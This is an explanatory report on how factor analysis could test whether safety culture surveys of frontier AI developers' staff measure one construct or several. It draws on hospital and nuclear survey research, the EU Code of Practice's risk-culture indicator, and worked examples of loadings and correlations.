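# Factor structure of safety culture surveys of AI developers' staff

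## Safety culture surveys and why AI developers might run them

A safety culture survey is a questionnaire in which staff rate statements about how their organisation handles safety. Nuclear operators, airlines and hospitals have used such surveys for decades to look for weaknesses before an accident exposes them. A survey's factor structure describes which statements people tend to rate alike and how many separate perceptions are needed to explain that pattern. Staff at companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) might hold one overall view of how seriously their employer takes safety. Or they might hold separate views on, for instance, leadership commitment, psychological safety (the belief that one can speak up without punishment), deference to expertise (letting whoever knows most decide, whatever their rank) and willingness to delay a release while a safety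 question is open.

### Safety culture and safety climate

The phrase "safety culture" came into general use after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, reviewed the accident later that year and said the plant had lacked a safety culture. Operators had switched off protective systems to finish a test. In a second review in 1992, the group put more of the blame on the reactor's design and widened its criticism of safety culture from the operators to the designers and regulators.

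In 1991, between the two reviews, the group defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that make nuclear safety an overriding priority. This definition is broad enough that a maintenance budget, a habit of obeying superiors and a private attitude to risk would all seem to count, and it does not require them to occur together.

In this report, safety culture means the shared values, assumptions and practices that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. Safety climate is narrower and means the priority that staff say they perceive safety to have at a given time. Safety climate is the older idea. The psychologist Dov Zohar published a study of it in 1980, based on a survey of workers in Israeli factories. The two terms now usually appear together. *Safety Culture Assessment Continuous Improvement in Aviation*, a review by the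 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines both before discussing methods of assessment.

Questionnaires measure safety climate, which is how staff perceive safety at the time of the survey. If an AI company postpones a launch over a safety concern and surveys its staff the following week, they will probably rate management well. The company's culture also includes how it treats the people who raise such concerns, such as whether it promotes them or quietly stops inviting them to meetings, but staff may not see enough of this to report it. To study it, researchers have to interview people, watch decisions being made and read internal documents. The questionnaires are still usually called "safety culture surveys".

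### Items, factors and loadings

Each question or statement in a survey is an item. A typical one might read "My manager would support me if I asked to hold a release", with a rating scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A single item is a weak measure because people misread statements, answer with one bad week in mind, or differ in what they mean by "support". Survey designers therefore write several items on each topic and look at how the answers correlate.

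If staff who agree with the item about holding a release also tend to agree that managers listen to bad news and that safety teams get the computing power they need, the three answers may have a common cause. A factor is an unobserved variable that the analyst assumes in order to explain such a pattern. An item's loading shows how strongly it is related to the factor. With one factor and standardized loadings, the factor accounts for 64% of the variation in answers to an item with a loading of 0.8, but only 4% for an item with a loading of 0.2, which is therefore a poor measure of the factor.

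The analyst names the factor and can get the name wrong. Three items might rise and fall together because they all reflect leadership commitment, or because they all reflect how much people like their boss. This is one reason professional standards treat factor results as only part of the case for a survey. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations for education and psychology publish jointly, describe validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores. The 2014 edition lists five sources of such evidence: the content of the test, the mental processes people use in answering, internal structure, relations with other variables, and the consequences of testing.

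Internal-structure evidence shows that the relations among a survey's items match the construct the survey is supposed to measure. Factor analysis mostly supplies this kind of evidence. If a company says its survey measures four aspects of safety culture, the answers should fall into four groups that roughly match those aspects. A survey could pass that test and still fail on relations with other variables, for example if teams with high scores reported no more problems and had no fewer incidents than teams with low scores.

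### One score or a profile

The results a developer can reasonably report depend on whether safety culture is one thing or several. Suppose two companies survey their staff on four topics, each scored out of 5. The first scores 3.8 on every topic. The second scores 4.6 on leadership commitment, 4.6 on psychological safety, 4.4 on deference to expertise and 1.6 on willingness to delay. Both average 3.8. Anyone who sees only the average will think the two safety cultures are equally strong, even though staff at the second company expect it to release a model on schedule whatever the safety team finds.

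A single score has advantages when the topics measure much the same thing. Pooling all the items cancels out more of their random error, so a shorter survey gives a steadier result. Separate scores can mislead in that case. If two topics overlap almost completely, a gap of 0.2 between their scores is mostly noise, and a company that reorganises its reporting lines to close it is wasting its time.

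Factor analysis normally works from correlations, which ignore how high or low the average answers are. Suppose every employee rates willingness to delay exactly two points below leadership commitment. The two ratings then correlate perfectly, and the analysis will produce a single factor, even though the company has an obvious weak spot. A one-factor result means that people who rate their company higher than their colleagues do on one topic tend to do the same on the others. It supports using one score to compare people or, with further checks, teams, but finding weak spots still requires looking at the average for each topic.

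Regulators in other industries have tended to choose profiles. *A practical guide for enhancing safety culture*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), rests on a survey tool with six dimensions: senior leadership, line management, immersion, accountability, challenge and reporting. The ONR adopted these after some dissatisfaction with existing models. Its *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* cites critics who found that earlier models lacked conceptual grounding and were hard to turn into measurements. The six dimensions may not correspond to six factors in the answers, and only an analysis of the data can show whether they do.

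### Measure 8.3 of the EU Code of Practice

AI developers have had a specific reason to consider staff surveys since July 10, 2025, when the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was published. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

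The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the groups that drafted the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to say who is responsible for systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks from those models), give those people adequate resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the full text of Measure 8.3, which gives seven examples of indicators of such a culture. One is that anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels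 for doing so, and can understand the company's framework, the document that sets out how it manages those risks.

This single indicator combines three things: comfort with speaking up, awareness of reporting channels, and understanding of the framework. Comfort is a perception of what will happen to someone who speaks. Awareness is knowledge of a fact, which a company can raise in an afternoon by emailing all staff. A short quiz would probably measure understanding better than a rating scale, since people who have misunderstood a document do not usually know it. The three need not rise together. For example, an engineer who has used the reporting channel and seen nothing come of it knows the channel well, but may be less comfortable speaking up for that reason.

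Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of staff know the channels, 85% understand the framework and 35% feel comfortable raising a concern. The average is 70%, but the share of staff for whom all three hold could be anywhere from 10% to 35%, depending on how much the answers overlap. Calculating that share requires each person's answers to all three questions, which are also the data used in factor analysis.

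The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reports some early evidence, from doctoral research, that workplace culture kept engineers from acting on risks they recognised. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this. They study AI engineers in general, so the finding may not apply to staff at the few frontier developers.

The other six indicators cover ground that a staff survey could also reach:

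- leaders who set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework to staff
- room to challenge decisions about systemic risk
- incentives and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking
- reporting channels that staff use and managers act on
- a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy
- no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities

The list in Measure 8.3 does not include willingness to delay. The Code has a separate commitment on whether risks are acceptable, which covers the decision to go ahead with a model or hold back. A company could therefore build a survey around Measure 8.3 without asking its staff whether they expect the company to stop when it should.

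The measure leaves the design of the survey entirely to the company. It specifies no question wording, minimum response rate, pass mark or duty to publish. The drafters listed conditions under which they presume a company has complied with Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, but for culture they gave only examples. Three yes-or-no questions would arguably satisfy the text as well as a 40-item questionnaire would, but only the questionnaire could show whether the three parts of the indicator belong together.

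### What existing measurements cover

Journalists have reported unease among AI developers' staff for some time. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report for the US government whose co-author found the level of concern hard to overstate. In November 2026, Axios drew on more than 20 interviews about OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that researchers and executives were split over how fast to develop AI and whether people could keep control of it (summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*). If that split is real, it is a reason to ask staff directly, because executives may see the culture quite differently from the people who work for them. Interviews cannot show how common a view is, or whether the people who worry about pace are also the people who are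 afraid to speak.

The best-known questionnaire in the field goes to companies. It is sent by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and grades developers in a regular safety index. In the 2025 round, the institute asked whether each company had a whistleblowing policy for staff who work on frontier AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). OpenAI pointed to a public policy and xAI to a non-public one, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. The survey in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) has 34 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing policies and the rest on outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams.

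Five of eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 index, according to Fortune (2025), and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put participation in the next one at more than half. Even with full participation, the survey would not be suitable for factor analysis, because one set of answers per company gives far fewer rows than there are questions. The survey also records which policies exist, such as a whistleblowing policy, but not whether employees who know about them intend to use them.

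A second approach is to score companies' documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. One part of the assessment is risk culture, which comprises tone from the top, risk awareness and speak-up culture. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, with 75%, for building awareness of risk into daily work, and Anthropic and xAI scored 50% each. Despite this, Nvidia's framework as a whole scored 16%, just below the median of 18%.

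Stelling and colleagues add up their criteria with weights that reflect their own view of what matters for managing risk. This is a legitimate way to build an index, and the criteria do not need to correlate. But the index cannot show whether the criteria measure one construct or several, because the researchers grouped them before scoring anything. They also warn that a developer's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework.

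As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published factor analysis of a safety culture survey of staff at any frontier AI developer, though companies may well have unpublished results. Companies do sometimes poll their employees on safety questions, and sometimes rely heavily on the answers. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Anthropic based that case mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The questions were about the model's capabilities, not safety culture.

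An October 2026 survey is closer in subject. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by a firm called Movchan Agency said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%). The 82% figure deserves caution because somebody who let an inflated accuracy claim pass in a sales meeting counts the same as somebody who said nothing about a dangerous model. "AI workers" is also a far larger group than the staff of frontier developers, and percentages for single questions cannot show which answers are correlated.

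The most relevant effort is an anonymous survey that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect employees in AI, is running with Coventry University. AIWI is asking staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they might raise, what stops them, how their employer evaluates concerns and which channels exist for raising them. The core survey takes five minutes and an extended part takes ten. AIWI has promised a report, but the survey has not yet produced results.

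Outsiders who want to survey these companies face resistance. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the initiative says that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. A developer can survey its own staff without this resistance, but they have more reason to wonder who will read their answers. The initiative has tried to remove that worry by making every question optional, including the one about where the respondent works. This probably brings in people who would otherwise not respond, but it also limits how the data can be used. Responses that don't name an employer still help to show which answers go together, but they can't be used to compare companies.

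## Four proposed dimensions and the scales that measure them

Leadership commitment, psychological safety, deference to expertise and willingness to delay come from different lines of research. The first two have established questionnaires. Two items in a well-known, broader scale measure deference to expertise, and willingness to delay appears to have no standard scale. Most of the factor results below come from hospitals, and none come from a frontier AI developer.

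### Leadership commitment

Since Zohar's 1980 study, researchers on safety climate have argued that staff work out what an organisation values by watching what managers do when safety conflicts with other goals. Almost every company has a policy that puts safety first, so staff learn little from it. They learn more from seeing whether senior people praise or punish a manager who missed a deadline because they were fixing a hazard. Leadership commitment is the resulting perception of whether those in charge put safety first in words, money and decisions.

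The Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, has one subscale on hospital management and another on the respondent's own supervisor. In *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*, Hata, Nitta and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,756 responses to a Japanese version from staff at a university hospital. Their confirmatory factor analysis supported the survey's 12 planned factors, including separate factors for management and supervisors, although one fit index fell short of the usual standard. Leadership commitment may therefore consist of two perceptions, one of senior management and one of the direct supervisor. For example, an engineer at an AI company could trust their team lead but think that the chief executive would release a model regardless of its risks.

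Researchers found much less separation between dimensions in Norwegian nursing homes. *Psychometric properties of the Nursing Home Survey on Patient Safety Culture* reports that management support, organisational learning and overall perceptions of safety overlapped almost completely in 347 responses, with correlations of 0.94. The researchers merged the three into one factor and said that this suited the way Norwegian nursing homes are organised. In a small home, the manager whom staff rate for support may also review mistakes and set routines. Frontier developers have more layers of management, so the university hospital is probably the closer comparison.

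A typical item appears in *Spillover effects of organizational support for patient and workplace safety*: "Hospital management provides adequate resources to improve patient safety". For an AI developer, it could become "This company's leaders give safety teams enough computing power to do their work." Computing power is a good test of commitment because product teams want it too. But only some employees know how much the safety teams get. Someone in sales would probably guess from their general opinion of the company, which would make the item correlate with the other survey items.

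### Psychological safety

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks within the team. People who admit an error or ask for help may look incompetent, and can lose a promotion or a good assignment as a result. If they expect this, they tend to stay quiet even when speaking up would help the team. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesiveness, since members of a close-knit team may be especially reluctant to disagree. In her earlier research at one hospital, a nurse told her that people on the team were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake, while a nurse on another team said people got "put on trial".

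Edmondson's scale has seven items, including "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". Respondents rate each from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate", and the analyst reverses the scores of the three negative items. Edmondson tested the scale on 427 people in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Correlations between items ranged from 0.28 to 0.56 and averaged about 0.40.

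Edmondson also reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82. Alpha is the most common measure of a scale's internal consistency. For k standardized items with a mean correlation of r, it equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 0.82 for seven items and a mean correlation of 0.40. A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures only one thing, though researchers often present it that way. For example, if a scale has two groups of four items, and items correlate at 0.7 within a group and not at all across groups, the mean correlation is 0.3 and alpha is 0.77. Most researchers would accept that alpha, even though the two groups measure unrelated things.

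Edmondson's other analysis therefore matters more. It used principal components, a close relative of exploratory factor analysis, and the seven items fell on one component. When Edmondson added seven items on team learning, such as whether the team takes time to improve its way of working, the analysis gave two components that matched the two scales exactly. Yet the 51 teams' average scores on the two scales correlated at 0.80. The two topics were distinct in individual employees' answers, but teams with high psychological safety nearly always reported a lot of learning as well.

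Later studies have mostly found one factor, after some adjustments. In the Japanese hospital, the seven items fitted a single factor poorly, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit) of 0.112. Hata and colleagues treat 0.05 or below as good and 0.1 or above as poor. The item about mistakes had a negative loading, so staff who scored as safer on the other six items tended to score as less safe on this one. The researchers suggested that the item may work differently in a hierarchical hospital and dropped it. The remaining six items formed one factor, with loadings from 0.60 to 0.84.

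*Secure Base Leadership, Organizational Dehumanization, and Psychological Safety Among Intensive Care Nurses* used a Spanish version and dropped a different item, which states that no teammate would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts. Its loading was −0.28, and the researchers thought people read it as a negative statement because of its wording. Since each study dropped a different item, flawed wording or translation seems a better explanation than a second dimension of psychological safety. The Japanese result is less clear. Scoring an item in the opposite direction changes the sign of its loading but not the fit of the model, so some of the seven items probably had something in common beyond the single factor.

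Staff at AI developers may have more in common with academic researchers than with nurses. *Relationships between changing communication networks and changing perceptions of psychological safety* used the seven items with scholars in research teams and reported alphas between 0.69 and 0.88 across nine datasets. This suggests the items can work with researchers, although alpha does not show how many factors the items measure.

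Scales attributed to Edmondson do not all have the same content, so comparing their factor results requires checking the items first. *The impact of team psychological safety, occupational coping efficacy, and job satisfaction*, for example, credits Edmondson with a 16-item scale with four dimensions: speaking up, mutual respect, interpersonal risk-taking and trust.

Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First*, surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm to see whether psychological safety was associated with the use of AI tools. They measured three parts of it: individual psychological safety (four items, alpha 0.79), team respect (three items, 0.85) and team learning (four items, 0.87). They averaged all 11 items into one score without reporting a factor analysis. One of the team learning items is nearly the same as an item in Edmondson's separate scale of learning behaviour,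 so the average mixes psychological safety with learning behaviour, which Edmondson deliberately kept separate. Each extra point on the score was associated with 30% higher odds of using AI tools, but the single score can't show whether that came from feeling safe or from belonging to a team that likes trying new ways of working.

A version for an AI developer might read "People on my team can question a safety result without damaging their standing." The positive wording avoids the reversed scoring that may have caused trouble in Japan. But an item about the team could miss the main worry. Respondents to the Movchan Agency's October 2026 survey said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and losing equity, and teammates usually control neither. A researcher might raise a concern freely with close colleagues but never with an executive.

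### Deference to expertise

The idea of deference to expertise comes from case studies of high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, with very few accidents. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and colleagues described five principles that staff in these organisations follow. *The Safety Organizing Scale* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) presents nine items, written for hospital nurses, to cover these principles.

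| Principle | What it means | Content of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staying wary of the unexpected and looking for trouble early | Discussing what to look out for at handover; identifying activities that must not go wrong |
| Reluctance to simplify | Questioning assumptions to get a fuller picture | Discussing other ways to do normal work |
| Sensitivity to operations | Sharing information about the people and conditions on which safety depends | Knowing each other's skills; discussing who has special skills |
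| Commitment to resilience | Catching errors and recovering before they do serious harm | Talking about mistakes and learning from them; discussing how to prevent errors |
| Deference to expertise | Letting decisions in a crisis move to whoever knows most, whatever their rank | Using colleagues' unique skills to solve problems; pooling expertise in a patient crisis |

At an AI developer, deference might mean that a vice-president lets a junior engineer who knows the deployment system decide whether to withdraw a misbehaving model.

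Vogus and Sutcliffe received answers from 1,685 nurses in 125 units of 13 US hospitals. They modelled all nine items as one factor, which they called safety organizing. The loadings ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, with the two deference items at 0.67 and 0.61. Alpha was 0.88. Nurses who reported one of these practices in their unit evidently tended to report the others.

This result is only a weak reason to doubt that staff would see deference to expertise as separate from a careful team's other habits. Vogus and Sutcliffe did not report testing their single factor against a five-factor model. That comparison would have been difficult because reluctance to simplify has only one item, and an analyst needs several items to distinguish a factor from the random error in a single item. Vogus and Sutcliffe's fit figures for the nine items also match those of a larger model that included trust in the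 manager and commitment to the unit, so the figures don't show how well one factor fits the nine items alone.

Two error correlations in the model also suggest narrower factors. Vogus and Sutcliffe allowed the errors of the two deference items to correlate. Analysts usually add such a link when two items have more in common than the main factor can explain. They added another between the two items on learning from mistakes, which both belong to commitment to resilience. With three or four items per principle instead of two, these links might have become separate factors.

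More fundamentally, neither deference item mentions rank or who makes the decision. Nurses could truthfully report that they pool their expertise in every crisis even if the senior doctor listens to them all and then decides as he likes. The scale omits the part of the definition that separates deference from ordinary teamwork, so it can't show whether deference is a separate dimension.

A survey for an AI developer would need at least three or four items that contrast rank with knowledge. One might be "When a safety question comes up before a release, the person who knows most about it has more say than the most senior person." This item adapts the definition more than either existing item does, and nobody has tested it.

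Vogus and Sutcliffe tested whether safety organizing was distinct from nurses' opinions of their managers. Their model with separate factors for safety organizing, trust in the manager and commitment to the unit had a comparative fit index of 0.964 (the maximum is 1). When they merged safety organizing with trust in the manager, the index fell to 0.801. This suggests that a team's habits and its opinions of its boss are distinct, at least in hospitals. However, the two trust items covered the manager's fairness and integrity, not safety, so items on leaders' commitment to safety might have overlapped more with safety organizing.

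Later hospital studies also scored leadership separately from these habits. Examples include Vogus and Sutcliffe's *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* and *Turnover intention of hospital staff in Ontario, Canada*. But separate scores don't show that staff perceive leadership and these habits as separate.

### Willingness to delay

Willingness to delay applies to both training and release. It draws on an old theme in safety research, the conflict between safety and production. The drawbacks of stopping are immediate and visible, but nobody can point to an accident that it prevented. For an AI developer, one drawback is that a competitor may release first.

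The nearest existing items deal with production pressure and with stopping work. The newer version of the hospital survey asks whether the pace of work is so rushed that it harms patient safety. *Psychometric properties and criterion related validity of the Norwegian version* analyzed 1,002 responses and reports a loading of 0.79 for this item, on a factor that also covers staff shortages and long hours. The item measures how much pressure people are under, not how they would respond to it. An AI team could be badly rushed for months and still stop when an evaluation went wrong. Norwegian researchers have also used a scale on stopping work in dangerous situations. That is closer, but a nurse or rig worker who stops a task can usually act alone, and the hazard is already present. Postponing a model requires the company to decide, the delay may last weeks, and colleagues often dispute the risk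 behind it.

An item on delay can ask about the respondent, the team or top management:

- "I would ask to postpone a launch if a safety evaluation were unfinished."
- "My team would ask to postpone a launch if a safety evaluation were unfinished."
- "This company's leaders would postpone a launch if a safety evaluation were unfinished."

A respondent could strongly agree with the statement about themselves and strongly disagree with the one about leaders. The statement about oneself is also the easiest to agree with, because it describes a good intention and agreeing requires no action.

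Events at Anthropic in late 2026 show why the company's conduct and its employees' attitudes need separate items. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that developers must slow down enough to steer AI safely. The essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first stage of training, which uses vast amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The main aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

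Leaders make the decision to delay, and the announcement does not show whether employees had pressed for it, accepted it or thought six weeks far too long. At another company, staff could want to wait while executives refuse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who knew about that pause might conclude that their leaders will stop after an incident, but not that they would stop to prevent one.

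There is some direct evidence of what staff think. Axios reported that OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which Anthropic said that many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing. Signing such a letter is not quite the same as willingness to delay, because someone can want a slowdown that applies to every company and still oppose one that lets rivals pull ahead. Survey designers should therefore specify in the item whether competitors would continue during the delay.

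Factor analysis does not depend on item averages, so if even a dramatic delay led everyone to rate the item on leaders one point higher, the factor structure would stay the same. It would change only if employees interpreted the delay differently, for example if some saw it as proof of commitment and others as good publicity.

### Whom an item asks about

The choice between "I", "my team" and "this company" affects the answers in every part of a survey. Vogus and Sutcliffe deliberately used "we" in their items and told nurses to answer from the whole unit's point of view. They cite earlier research showing that such wording increases agreement within groups and differences between groups. In their data, 20% of the variation in scores was between units. For Edmondson's items about the team, 39% of the variation was between teams, compared with 3% for items about people's own motivation. The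 topic explains some of that gap, since motivation is more personal than a team's mood, but the wording probably contributed.

The Japanese hospital's results may reflect the same effect. Across individuals, psychological safety was linked about equally strongly to support from supervisors (a standardized estimate of 0.55) and from hospital management (0.47). Across the 98 departments analyzed, the link with supervisors rose to 0.79, while the link with management was nearly unchanged at 0.48. Departments have different supervisors but share the same top management. Ratings of supervisors and of psychological safety both describe conditions within a department, so they are more likely to vary together from one department to the next.

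Mixed wording makes such patterns hard to interpret. Reich and colleagues averaged items that included statements about "I", "my teammates" and "we". If they had found three factors, those could have reflected either distinct parts of psychological safety or just differences in whom the items describe.

To separate the two explanations, a survey has to ask about each topic in more than one way. The three statements on willingness to delay already do this, and the other items can follow the same pattern:

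| | Me | My team | This company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | I can question a safety result without damaging my standing. | People on my team can question a safety result without damaging their standing. | Anyone at this company can question a safety result without damaging their standing. |
| Deference to expertise | On safety questions, I follow whoever knows most, whatever their rank. | On safety questions, my team follows whoever knows most, whatever their rank. | On safety questions, this company's leaders follow whoever knows most, whatever their rank. |

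Leadership commitment does not fit fully into this design because it is, by definition, about those in charge. Some items can still cover the respondent's own manager and others top executives. With three items for every combination, the survey would have 27 items on the other three topics and six on leadership. The total of 33 is shorter than the 42-item hospital survey used in Japan.

### Four rival predictions

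If a developer ran this survey, the answers could plausibly take at least four forms.

Staff might answer every item from a single overall opinion of how seriously their employer takes safety. Items would then correlate about as strongly across topics as within them, and the factors in a four-factor model would have correlations close to 1 with each other. The Safety Organizing Scale has a single factor, which gives this explanation some support, but the scale covers only habits within a nursing unit. A correlation of 0.5 between psychological safety and willingness to delay would be strong evidence against a single underlying opinion, if a second sample gave a similar figure.

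Staff might instead hold four related but distinct views. Someone who rated the company above average on one topic would tend to do so on the others, but with many exceptions, and the factor correlations might lie between 0.4 and 0.8. This prediction would fail if two of the topics correlated at 0.95, because staff would not be telling them apart, or if the items on one topic split into several factors. There is no inherent reason to expect four factors. A survey in the nuclear industry produced nine, and the topics that can appear as factors depend on what the questionnaire's writers choose to ask about.

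Willingness to delay could also merge with leadership commitment. Few employees decide when a model launches, so their view of whether the company would wait may simply reflect their view of its leaders. The analysis would then give three factors, one of them combining delay and leadership. Something similar happened to management support in the Norwegian nursing homes. A correlation clearly below 1 between leadership items and delay items, even when both are about top executives, would be evidence against this prediction. That could happen if employees at the same company saw the same generous funding for safety teams but disagreed about whether it would lead to delays when needed. A survey in which all the delay items were about executives would make a merger more likely, so it also needs the versions about the respondent and the team.

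Finally, the items might group by whom they ask about, whatever their topic, with one factor for "I", one for "my team" and one for "this company". Singer, Meterko and colleagues (2007) based a 38-item survey on topics from high-reliability research and received 21,496 completed questionnaires from staff at 105 US hospitals. For this survey, a later review, *Assessing Patient Safety Culture in Hospital Settings*, lists three factors about the organisation, two about the unit, three about the individual and one other. The grouping by level fits the prediction, but each level has more than one factor, which suggests that topic mattered too.

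An analyst could test this prediction at an AI developer by checking which answers correlate with the statement that leaders would postpone a launch. If the correlation is stronger with "I would ask to postpone a launch" than with the statement that leaders follow whoever knows most, topic matters more than whom the item asks about, which would count against this prediction. The opposite result would count against four factors based on topic.

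A company could not make this comparison properly by simply combining the existing scales. Edmondson's items and the Safety Organizing Scale are both about the team, so if they formed separate factors, that would at least show that topic matters. But items on hospital management differ from both sets in topic and in the group they describe. If leadership commitment came out as a separate factor, nobody could tell which difference had caused it.

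## How factor analysis tests one construct against several

Factor analysis compares the correlations among staff's answers with the correlations that a proposed explanation would produce. If staff hold separate opinions on the four topics, items should correlate more strongly within a topic than across topics. Analysts have several ways to decide whether the difference is large enough to matter, which can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

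Suppose an AI developer gives its staff a survey of 16 items, four each on leadership commitment, psychological safety, deference to expertise and willingness to delay. Each item loads 0.7 on the factor for its topic. The four factors correlate with each other at 0.8 in one version of the example and at 0.5 in another. Figures for this survey given without a number of respondents leave out sampling error, so real results would vary around them.

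### From answers to correlations

The raw data form a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. The analyst calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives 120 correlations for 16 items. The rest of the analysis usually doesn't use the individual answers.

Ordinary correlations treat the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to the step from "disagree" to "neutral". Polychoric correlations instead assume that people have a continuous opinion and pick the nearest answer, and estimate how strongly the underlying opinions are related. According to *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling*, the choice between the two doesn't affect one common method of counting factors when answers are roughly symmetrical, but polychoric correlations work better when answers are skewed. Answers would be skewed if, for example, nine in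 ten employees agreed that their manager listens to bad news.

### The factor equation

The model treats each answer as the sum of two parts. One is the respondent's position on the factor, multiplied by the item's loading. The other is everything else that affected the answer, including random error and anything that only this item measures. For a whole survey, this leads to the equation

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ

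- Σ (sigma) is the matrix of correlations that the answers should have if the model is right.
- Λ (lambda) holds the loadings, with 16 rows for the items and four columns for the factors. The row for a leadership item has 0.7 in the leadership column and 0 in the other three.
- Φ (phi) holds the factor covariances. Analysts often set the variance of each factor to 1, which turns the covariances into correlations. Here Φ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 everywhere else.
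- Λᵀ is the same table of loadings with rows and columns swapped, so that the loadings of both items in a pair enter the calculation.
- Θ (theta) holds the error variances, which are 0.51 for every item. Its other entries are normally zero, because the model assumes that items have nothing in common apart from the factors. When Vogus and Sutcliffe let the errors of their two deference items correlate, they were relaxing this assumption.

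Two leadership items should therefore correlate at 0.7 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.49. A leadership item and a delay item should correlate at 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.392. Each item has a variance of 1, of which 0.49 comes from the factor and 0.51 from error.

With only one factor, all 120 correlations would be 0.49. With four factors that correlate at 0.8, the 96 correlations between items on different topics fall to 0.392, and with factor correlations of 0.5 they fall to 0.245. A drop from 0.49 to 0.392 is hard to detect when each correlation also contains sampling error.

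In practice the analyst sees only the correlations and has to estimate the loadings, factor correlations and error variances from them. Software tries different values until the correlation matrix they imply is as close as possible to the observed one.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst chooses the number of factors and the software estimates the loading of every item on every factor. With four factors, this survey has 64 loadings. They have no unique solution because the analyst can rotate the factors, which changes the loadings without changing the correlations they imply (*FactorFlow*, 2026).

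In the example, the factors correlate at 0.8, and each item has a loading of 0.7 on its own factor and zero on the other three. If the analyst requires uncorrelated factors, another solution gives each item a loading of 0.56 on its own factor and 0.24 on each of the others. Both solutions fit equally well, but the four topics are much harder to distinguish in the second. Rönkkö and Cho (2022) say in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* that researchers can rarely justify requiring factors to be uncorrelated. The requirement would be especially odd in a safety survey, because one would expect views of leadership to be related to views on delay.

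In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst states in advance which items belong to which factor. In the example, this fixes 48 of the 64 loadings at zero and leaves 16 to estimate. The data can therefore contradict the stated structure, which makes the method suitable for testing a theory, as Dueber (2020) points out in *A Bifactor Approach to Dimensionality Assessment*. Exploratory analysis is mostly for the early stages of developing a questionnaire, according to *Factor Analysis*, an introduction for medical educators. An AI developer could use it on the answers of half its staff and test the resulting structure on the other half, though each half might be too small.

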